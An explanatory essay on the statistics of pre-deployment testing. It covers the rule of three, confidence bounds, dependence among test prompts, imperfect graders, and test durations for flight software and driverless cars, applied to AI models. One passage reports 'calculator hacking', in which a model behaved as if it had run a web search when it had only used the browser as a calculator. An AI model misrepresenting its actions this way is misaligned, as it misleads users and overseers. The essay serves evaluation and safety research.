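# Why Passing Finite Tests Before Deployment Does Not Show That a System Is Safe in Use

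## What a pre-deployment test samples, and what it leaves out

Pre-deployment testing means trying a system on a limited number of cases before release to judge how it will behave once people rely on it. Engineers fire rocket engines on a test stand. AI companies send a new language model thousands of prompts and grade the answers. Whoever decides whether to release a system that passes must infer from the tested cases how it will behave in untested ones. This inference often goes wrong. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report explains that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate how AI performs in the real world.

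### Failures, rates and distributions

A failure is a type of outcome that the testers have decided they do not want, such as a wrong dose or a leaked password. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) represents failure as a function that returns 1 if a system's output contains a failure and 0 if it does not. A person or program has to compute that function, and a poorly chosen function can hide the failures that matter. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical language models, points out that a test that only measures refusals cannot distinguish a safe answer from a confidently wrong one.

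The failure rate is the probability that one use, drawn from a stated distribution, ends in a stated kind of failure. A distribution here is a mix of inputs and conditions, together with how often each occurs. For a chat model, the conditions include the language, the earlier turns of the conversation and any tools the model can operate. Testers draw their cases from the test distribution. The deployment distribution is the mix that occurs in actual use.

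In symbols, let D(c) be the share of distribution D that consists of case c, and let f(c) be the probability that the system fails on that case. The failure rate under D is then

r(D) = Σ D(c) × f(c), summed over all cases c.

The value f(c) is a probability rather than a yes or no because chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a fixed query makes the model produce a specified behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They found many queries for which it was above zero but below one in a hundred. Some prompts that the model refused nearly every time still produced usable dangerous instructions when the researchers sampled often enough.

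A system therefore has a separate failure rate for each distribution of cases. The sentence "This model fails 0.1% of the time" is meaningful only if the mix of cases is specified. Testers measure the failure rate r under the test distribution, but the people deciding on release want to know r under the deployment distribution.

### Why testing is sampling

The Guide to the SWEBOK, a standard reference work on software engineering, defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite domain of possible executions. Even a finite domain can be too large to test completely. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that a computer his university had bought multiplied 27-bit integers correctly. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of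 microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The only option was to check the results for a feasible number of pairs, which he called "testing by sampling", and this might miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications before it wore out. Programmers still need all of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. Dijkstra concluded from this, in a line people still repeat, that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!"

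The claim applies only when the tester wants to rule out every bug, the mechanism has too many cases to try, and the tester looks only at its inputs and outputs. A programmer who can try every input can establish correctness by doing so, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. This is now feasible for the multiplier, since a processor that performs a billion multiplications a second would get through all 2^54 pairs in about seven months. A programmer who can look inside the mechanism has another option, which is the one Dijkstra wanted people to use. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes studying a mechanism's internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. Later, in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) called testing "hopelessly inadequate"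 for showing the absence of bugs and said that a convincing proof was the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly.

Passed tests are still evidence about how often a system fails, and Dijkstra's remark doesn't deny this. A random sample of multiplications can give good evidence of whether the circuit gets more than one in a thousand wrong. Dijkstra wanted to know whether it ever went wrong, which is a natural question about a component that thousands of programs will depend on. People who test AI systems more often want to know how frequently they fail. Li and colleagues describe the same difference in aims. They say that software testers typically try to cover the space of inputs and outputs evenly, whereas AI testers try to cover the ways people will use the system.

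No hardware could test a language model on every possible prompt. A prompt of just 100 tokens (word fragments), from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^500 forms, and because the answers vary at random, even testing each one once would not rule out failures. Passing on one wording is also weak evidence that the model will pass on a similar one, because similar prompts can have very different failure probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment in which another model rewrote harmful queries 25 times. Rewriting could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

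A fixed set of test questions is a sample, even when the testers do not think of it as one. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", the score across all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

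### Ten thousand passes, a billion queries

Suppose a company sends a new chat model 10,000 test prompts, and the model passes every one. The company then releases the model, which answers a billion queries a day.

The example, in which a single day of use is 100,000 times as large as the whole test, uses realistic numbers. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and daily use at billions. The United Nations University digest *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that by mid-2025 ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users and received about 2.5 billion messages a day. Adam Fry, who heads consumer products at OpenAI, put weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

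Three gaps separate those 10,000 passes from a claim that the model is safe in use. There may be too few tests to show a rare failure (size). Some cases may be more or less common in the tests than in use (distribution). Use may include conditions that the tests never contained (novelty). These gaps need different remedies, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged, but people often group all three as "the tests weren't good enough".

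A test can be too small to catch a rare fault even when its prompts are representative. If the company draws its 10,000 prompts at random from the queries that users will send, the test and deployment distributions are identical. If one query in a million triggers a fault in the model, the probability that all 10,000 prompts miss it is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. The model almost certainly passes, and then fails about 1,000 times a day in use. Passing all 10,000 prompts supports only an upper limit on the failure rate, the zero-failure bound, of roughly 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is far above one in a million. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short account of the work by Jones and colleagues, gives a similar case in which a technique for getting round a model's safeguards may look useless after thousands of attempts in an evaluation and still succeed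 after a million in deployment.

More testing does not correct for a mix of test prompts that differs from the mix of queries in use. Suppose a model never fails in English but fails on one query in 100 in other languages. Only 10 of the 10,000 test prompts are in other languages, while half of the queries in use are. (Half is about right, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users.) The model has about a 90% chance of passing every test prompt, yet in use it fails on one query in 200, which is five million failures a day at a billion queries a day. More prompts from the same mix would eventually turn up some failures, but the measured failure rate would settle at one in 100,000, and the true rate is 500 times higher.

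Novelty remains a problem even when the test is enormous and its mix of cases perfectly matches last month's use. Suppose that on the day of release, the company connects the model to its users' email accounts. If no earlier conversation involved an inbox, no number of them could have shown whether the model forwards private messages to the wrong person. In the formula, D(c) is zero in the test distribution for every such case. This is the extreme form of a distribution gap, but it deserves its own name because a statistician can make up for an undersampled condition by giving its results more weight only if the test produced some. Adding fifty email tasks to the test would end the novelty, but fifty might not be enough, and the tasks might not resemble what users ask for.

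*Safety That Does Not Transfer* reports on six models that answered clinical questions in two languages. All six were competent in English, but that competence did not reliably carry over to the other language. The researchers attribute the problem to the class of model that deployments with few resources can use, a tier below the most capable "frontier" models. They advise against relying on models of that class for clinical guidance in any language in which nobody has evaluated them. A substantial proportion of the failures were fluent and assured, so a user would have had little warning. The study covers only 128 responses in one pair of languages, too few to show how common the problem is. It does show that a developer could test such a model thoroughly in English, document the results and release it as safe without ever testing it in the language the patients speak.

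### Sampling from real conversations

Developers can narrow the distribution gap considerably. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They write that conventional safety tests often use "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", because testers pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's researchers instead start from conversations that users had with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They then count the misbehaviour in the replies and use the count to forecast misbehaviour after release.

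The accuracy of a forecast depends partly on how closely the test sample matches use. When the researchers started from recent ChatGPT conversations, their forecasts differed from the rates they later observed by a factor of 1.75 on average. When they started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44. The test environment also matters. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the environment in which they generated the replies and the live product.

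Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the other two gaps remain. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old conversations may not reveal risks that come with a new ability or a new connection to the outside world. Use also changes without any change to the product. OpenAI found that, six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried with ChatGPT.

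### What tests do achieve

Testing is still useful, most obviously for finding faults, as Dijkstra acknowledged. Once developers have seen a failure, they can often fix it or at least plan for its return, which is why Li and colleagues concentrate on failures that have not yet surfaced. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noticed it only after release. When Williams and colleagues later applied their method to that model, their automated audit detected the behavior, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

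Tests also let developers compare versions of a system, but how well a comparison predicts behaviour in use depends on the prompts. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of forbidden content whose frequency in use had changed by at least half from one model to the next, and checked whether tests had correctly predicted a rise or a fall. Tests on a sample of ordinary conversations were right 92% of the time. Tests on prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before were right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

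A run of passes is evidence that failures are not common, as long as the test cases are drawn independently from the mix of inputs in question. If one query in a thousand triggered a fault in the chat model, the chance of 10,000 passes in a row would be about 1 in 22,000.

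## The failure rate that a run of passed tests can rule out

Ten thousand straight passes almost rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, but not a rate of one in a million. The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the passes, and here it lies between those two rates.

### From a clean run to an upper limit

Let p be the system's failure rate under the test distribution. Each test then passes with probability 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

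(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Had the failure rate been any higher than this, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications. They gave the rule for n above 30, where the approximation is good. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

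| Tests, all passed | Rule of three | Exact 95% bound | Exact 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.88% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% | 0.153% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02995% | 0.046% |

So 3,000 passes put the upper bound on the failure rate just below 0.1%. The chat model with 10,000 passes could still fail on 0.03% of queries, or 300,000 times a day at a billion queries a day. Making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many passes.

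The row for 520 tests matches AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gives no harmful answers on AdvBench could still answer about one prompt in 174 harmfully. Kaur wants laboratories to publish that figure rather than just report that they observed no harmful outputs.

### What 95% confidence means

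The calculation above started from a failure rate and gave the probability of a clean run. The probability of a failure rate, given a clean run, is a different quantity, and it depends on how common bad systems were before testing. The bound therefore does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, though even specialists describe it this way. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains a 95% confidence level as a "more than 19-in-20" chance that the software has the property in question.

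Suppose developers test 100 models on 3,000 prompts each. Ninety are bad models that fail on one prompt in a thousand on average, and ten are good models that never fail. About 5% of the bad models, four or five of them, pass by luck, and all ten good ones pass too. Nearly a third of the models that pass therefore have a failure rate above the 95% bound. With the same test and the same bound, but ninety good models and ten bad ones, only about one passing model in 180 would be bad.

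The 95% means that if many teams tested systems and each calculated an upper limit from the failures it counted, at least 95% of those limits would lie above the true failure rates. The blog Decision Science News illustrates this by plotting the limits against known rates. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) call this interpretation "rather contrived" because it relies on experiments that nobody has performed.

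The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A run of 10,000 passes is far more likely if the true rate is one in a million than if it equals the bound, and most likely if the rate is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when testers see no harmful samples, the standard exact interval has a lower limit of zero. The figure of 300,000 failures a day is therefore also an upper limit, and the true number could be 300 or none.

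Treating the upper bound as an estimate of the failure rate can make comparisons misleading and exaggerate the total risk. If one model passes 1,000 tests and another passes 10,000, the second has a bound ten times lower, but only because its testers ran more tests. Adding bounds together exaggerates the risk. If 10,000 tests reveal none of ten distinct kinds of failure, each kind has a bound of 0.03%, and the ten bounds add up to 0.3%. Yet the same passes bound the combined rate of all ten kinds at 0.03%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this exaggeration and about using the rule of three for comparisons. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, advise analysts to be "candid" rather than conservative, which means stating what they believed before the test and calculating how the result changes it.

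### How much of the confidence was there before the test

In Bayesian statistics, the analyst gives each possible failure rate a prior probability and then shifts probability towards the rates that make the observed result more likely. Littlewood and Strigini applied this method to software that runs continuously, so they counted hours rather than queries. If the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t0 hours without failing is e^(−λt0).

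To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they gave every value of λ the same weight. After t0 failure-free hours, the weight on each value becomes t0 × e^(−λt0). The chance of surviving a further time t is the average of e^(−λt) over those weights:

R(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t0 × e^(−λt0) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t), integrating over all λ from zero upwards.

When t equals t0, the probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 is one in eleven. By the same reasoning, a system that has passed 10,000 test queries has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of handling a billion more without a failure.

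With this flat prior, the probability that λ lies below 3/t0 is 95%, so an observer who really held the prior could correctly read the confidence bound as a probability about λ. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is "rather unrealistic", but they chose it because another common way of representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when there are no failures. They then asked what a more realistic observer would need to believe.

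Their example is a system that must have a median time to failure of a million hours, which means an even chance of surviving that long. The testers have only 1,000 failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini describe the observer's prior with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. The survival formula becomes

R(t) = ((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a.

R(1,000,000) equals one half when, for example, a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Setting t0 to zero shows that, before the test, this observer gave the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raised that to 50%. The pair a = 0.5 and b = 332,333 also gives one half, but from a starting point of 49.9%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who trusts the system this much after so short a test must have largely trusted it already.

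Some priors do change more. An observer who thinks the system fails either every ten hours or hardly ever will learn a lot from 1,000 hours without a failure, which almost rule out the first possibility. But the test does little to distinguish between failure rates that are too low to show up in it. Software that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a 99% chance of passing, and software that fails once in a million hours has a 99.9% chance. An observer who ends up much more confident in the lower rate must have reasons other than the test.

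Kaur makes a similar calculation for AI models, using odds. Passing all 520 AdvBench prompts multiplies the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but multiplies the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. Passing every prompt is strong evidence against a failure rate only if that rate would probably have produced failures in the test.

### What the bound assumes

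The formula (1 − p)^n treats each test as a toss of the same biased coin. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, called this way of modelling software "flawed". A conventional program with a fault fails every time it receives the triggering input, which doesn't look much like a coin toss. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, had already explained that the randomness comes from the program's surroundings, because nobody knows when the triggering input will next arrive. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied to Daniels and Tudor that their examples broke the conditions that the coin model requires. That seems the right way to frame the dispute, but the conditions are hard to meet, and AI tests often break them.

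Near-duplicate prompts make a test look larger than it is because their results are not independent. Suppose the company made its 10,000 prompts by writing ten versions each of 1,000 distinct prompts. If all ten versions of a prompt always pass or fail together, the test contains only 1,000 independent results. The bound on the failure rate is then 0.3% instead of 0.03%, and the model could be failing three million times a day.

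Versions of a prompt rarely agree so perfectly, because rewording can considerably change the chance of a harmful answer. Statisticians allow for partial agreement by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 prompts count as about 5,300 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.057%. Kaur cautions that using this effective number in the formula for the bound is only a first approximation.

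The loss can be much greater in practice. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules, and calculated an effective sample size of about 130. With a perfect score, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.3% based on the effective sample size, compared with 0.045% based on the number of questions. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. By Kaur's count, a human expert who attacks a system with a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has likewise run one trial.

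Results can also depend on each other through the system's memory. Ladkin's 2015 paper contrasts operating systems, which accumulate internal state as they run, with some nuclear protection systems, which return to the same starting state after each use. Each use of such a protection system can count as an independent trial. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations is closer to an operating system, and testers who start every test with an empty memory will not see failures that build up over weeks.

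The passes have to come from the version that people will use. Suppose a model passes 9,000 tests, fails one, and then passes another 1,000 after its developers fix the fault. Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the passes since the fix, which gives a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. This discards evidence that is probably still relevant, because most fixes leave most behaviour unchanged. But we cannot tell from the earlier passes whether the fix introduced a new fault, and Littlewood points out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The same applies to other updates, including retraining, which can alter a language model's answers to prompts unrelated to the change.

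**The reported run must not be chosen for its result.** A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 of them. If the company tries 20 fresh sets of 3,000 prompts, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run and could report only that one. The full record would contain about 60 failures in 60,000 tests. This can happen without dishonesty. A team may test 20 candidate models and release the one that passed, or blame each failed run on a problem with the setup and start again.

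Developers who test, find a failure, fix it and test again get another chance to pass by luck each time, even if the fixes achieve nothing. *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines how long the next test should be. A team can at least set the number of tests in advance and report every attempt. Kaur recommends that laboratories register their sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide on deployment.

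The 3/n bound assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the rate of visible failures is s × p, where p is the true failure rate. A run of n tests with nothing flagged bounds the visible rate at 3/n, so it bounds the true rate at 3/(s × n). A grader that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the bound. With such a grader, 10,000 apparent passes by the chat model would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06%, or 600,000 failures a day.

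When an imperfect grader flags no failures, testers have to correct the bound on the failure rate rather than the measured rate, and for that they need to know s, the share of failures that the grader catches. The usual correction, used in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the measured score using the grader's error rates. If the grader raises no false alarms, this amounts to dividing the share of answers flagged as failures by s. When no answers are flagged, the result is zero however poor the grader is.

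*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case in which s was close to zero. An AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand was tested with an automated quality gate, which passed all 100 conversations in one batch. The rule of three would have put the failure rate below 3%, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model that graded them wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125. The gate did not use the model's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

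Measuring s once may not be enough, because it can change with the material. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of a model's answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a safety grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. Asking the same grader repeatedly adds little. In experiments in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. If a grader misses a whole class of failures every time, no number of passed tests can put an upper limit on how often those failures occur.

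A bound on the failure rate from testing applies to actual use only if the tests contain the same mix of cases. Kaur shows that if all the failures fall among cases that are very rare in the tests but make up nearly all of actual use, a run of passed tests places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

Even a small mismatch between the recorded inputs and a customer's inputs can lead to failures that the records don't show. Ladkin's example is a program that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records contain no use of that mode. A customer's inputs occasionally include the combination but otherwise match the records exactly, and the program fails each time the combination occurs.

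## How much testing very low failure rates would take

Even a test with none of these defects has to run longer to rule out a lower failure rate. Flight-control engineers work to limits many orders of magnitude below one failure in a thousand.

### Ten billion hours for one failure

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long such testing would take. Their main example is a flight system whose probability of failing during a 10-hour flight must be at most 10^-9, or one in a billion.

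That limit is more reasonable than it looks. The usual limit for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Butler and Finelli's example is ten times stricter because it allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours rather than one.

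Let p be the probability that the software fails on one input, and K the number of inputs it receives per hour. The probability P of at least one failure in t hours is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

The average time to the first failure is t / −ln(1 − P). With t = 10 and P = 10^-9, this is about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers can divide the hours among several copies of the system, as long as each copy receives its own inputs.

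| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten copies. The 114 years is only the average wait for one failure in a system that just meets the requirement. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than required, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure.

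### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the wait much

Developers normally fix each bug they find during testing, and the program fails less and less often. A "reliability growth model" fits a curve to this improvement and predicts how reliable the program is after the latest fix. If the curve is steep, one might hope to extrapolate to a failure rate of 10^-9 without the million years of testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In program A1, the failure probability per input was 98% at the first bug and less than 0.08% at the sixth. The points lie roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with the probability falling by a factor of about four from each bug to the next.

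The program receives ten inputs a second, so a 10-hour flight contains 360,000 of them, and the failure probability per input has to be below 10^-9 / 360,000, or 2.8 × 10^-15. On the fitted line, the 24th bug is the first that rare, so the developers would have to find and remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would appear about once in 10^14 inputs, and at a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

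The model predicts how rare the 23rd bug will be, but testers still have to find it. Just before that bug is removed, the program is already close to the target, so waiting for it to fail takes almost as long as waiting for a failure in a program that meets the target. For A1, extrapolation cuts the wait from 1.14 million years to 340,000 years, a factor of about three, which is slightly less than the fourfold gap between one bug and the next.

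A line through six points is a poor basis for a prediction eleven orders of magnitude away. Butler and Finelli accept the line only for the sake of argument, to show that even steady improvement would take too long. In practice, progress may well slow down. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the later ones take longer to find and removing them reduces the failure rate less.

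Edward Adams of IBM analysed design faults that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. According to Littlewood and Strigini, he found that about a third of the faults in such large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A laboratory running the software on 100 machines would wait 50 years, on average, to see an error from any particular one of these faults. A program with a thousand of them would fail about once every five years, and removing one would barely change that rate.

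Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, estimates that the best statistical testing finds faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation. Adams's rare faults are more than 400 times rarer than that. Ladkin says that a third of customers' reports were about these rare faults, and concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. Littlewood and Strigini say they were a third of the faults instead. If so, Ladkin's limit is too low, because one fault that causes a failure every five years causes as many failures as a thousand of the rare ones.

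### Systems that can be tested faster than they are used

There is an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If testing one input takes a time R, the average wait for a failure is about R × K × t / P. Butler and Finelli kept R at a tenth of a second and varied K, again for a failure probability of 10^-9 over ten hours:

| Inputs in actual use | Average wait for a failure in testing |
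|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Testers could, in theory, demonstrate a very low failure rate in a few weeks for an emergency shutdown system that makes a decision only once a month. Butler and Finelli thought that few of the systems they cared about could be tested this quickly. Testers can't choose the input rate, K, and a flight computer needs ten or more inputs a second. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, which raises the test time per input, R. Checking whether each answer is right also often takes longer than producing it. A slow input rate doesn't make extrapolation practical either. If program A1 received one input a minute and testers could run it 1,000 times faster than that, finding the last bug needed for a rate of one failure in a billion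 hours would still take 42 years.

A chat model fits the exception much better than a flight computer does, because its use is naturally counted in queries rather than hours, and a company can run huge numbers of queries in parallel. To bring the 95% bound down to one failure in a billion queries, the model has to pass three billion queries without a failure, which would take three days on hardware that can serve a billion a day. Developers could demonstrate very low rates this way for failures that a program can recognise with certainty, such as an answer in the wrong file format.

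Most failures that people worry about are harder to recognise. If a person needed one minute to check each answer, checking three billion would take 25,000 people a full working year. An automatic grader is much faster, but the testers then have to know what share of failures it misses. They need examples of the failure to measure that, and they probably have none for a failure that occurs once in a billion queries. They also need three billion independent prompts that resemble future use, and before release the only plausible source is people's conversations with earlier models.

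Running copies in parallel also assumes that the risk stays constant over time. Butler and Finelli rely on this assumption when they treat 10,000 copies running for one hour as equivalent to one copy running for 10,000 hours. It may not hold for an AI agent that accumulates notes over weeks of work. Agents also spend time waiting for outside events, such as a colleague's reply. Testers can shorten the wait by simulating the colleague, but the result is then only as reliable as the simulation.

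### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Road traffic is a much easier case than aviation because human drivers set a lower standard. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death every 3.7 million hours of driving, about 2,700 times the failure rate in the flight example.

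In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they meet this standard. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence would take 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

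The figure of 275 million miles applies only if the risk per mile stays constant, so the software has to stay the same and the test roads have to be typical of those the cars will later use. The distance also depends on the confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the test would take only 64 million miles, while at 99% it would take about 420 million. Passing the test would show only that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers, not that they are safer.

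The strictest assumption is that nobody dies during the test. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, as the confidence level implies. But a car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe would have a death about one time in four. A death during the test would therefore be weak evidence that the car is worse than a person, and the developer would need many more miles to find out.

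Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their fatality rate, rather than just bound it. When x deaths occur independently, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √x deaths, or 1.96 / √x as a share of the count. For a margin of 20%, x has to be (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. If the cars killed people as often as human drivers do, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. At a tenth of that rate, they would take 88 billion miles, so measuring the rate takes more driving as the cars get safer.

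Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to bound the cars' injury rate at the human level. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars to the public.

### What Waymo's driverless miles show

Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's project, has nearly covered the distance. Its safety data page reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. At more than 4 million miles a week, the cars would have passed 275 million miles in July.

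Waymo publishes percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts follow.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

Luck can't explain these differences. If Waymo's cars had serious crashes at the benchmark rate, the chance of three or fewer where 58 were expected would be far below one in a billion billion. A more realistic worry is that the benchmark is wrong. Waymo calculates it from police records for the areas where its cars operate, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for some factors, including the time of day. But if the correct number were 29 rather than 58, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would still be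 only about one in a billion.

Most of this analysis comes from Waymo or its partners, and critics have asked for more independent work, as Quartz reported in July 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since provided some in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest a person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

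For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

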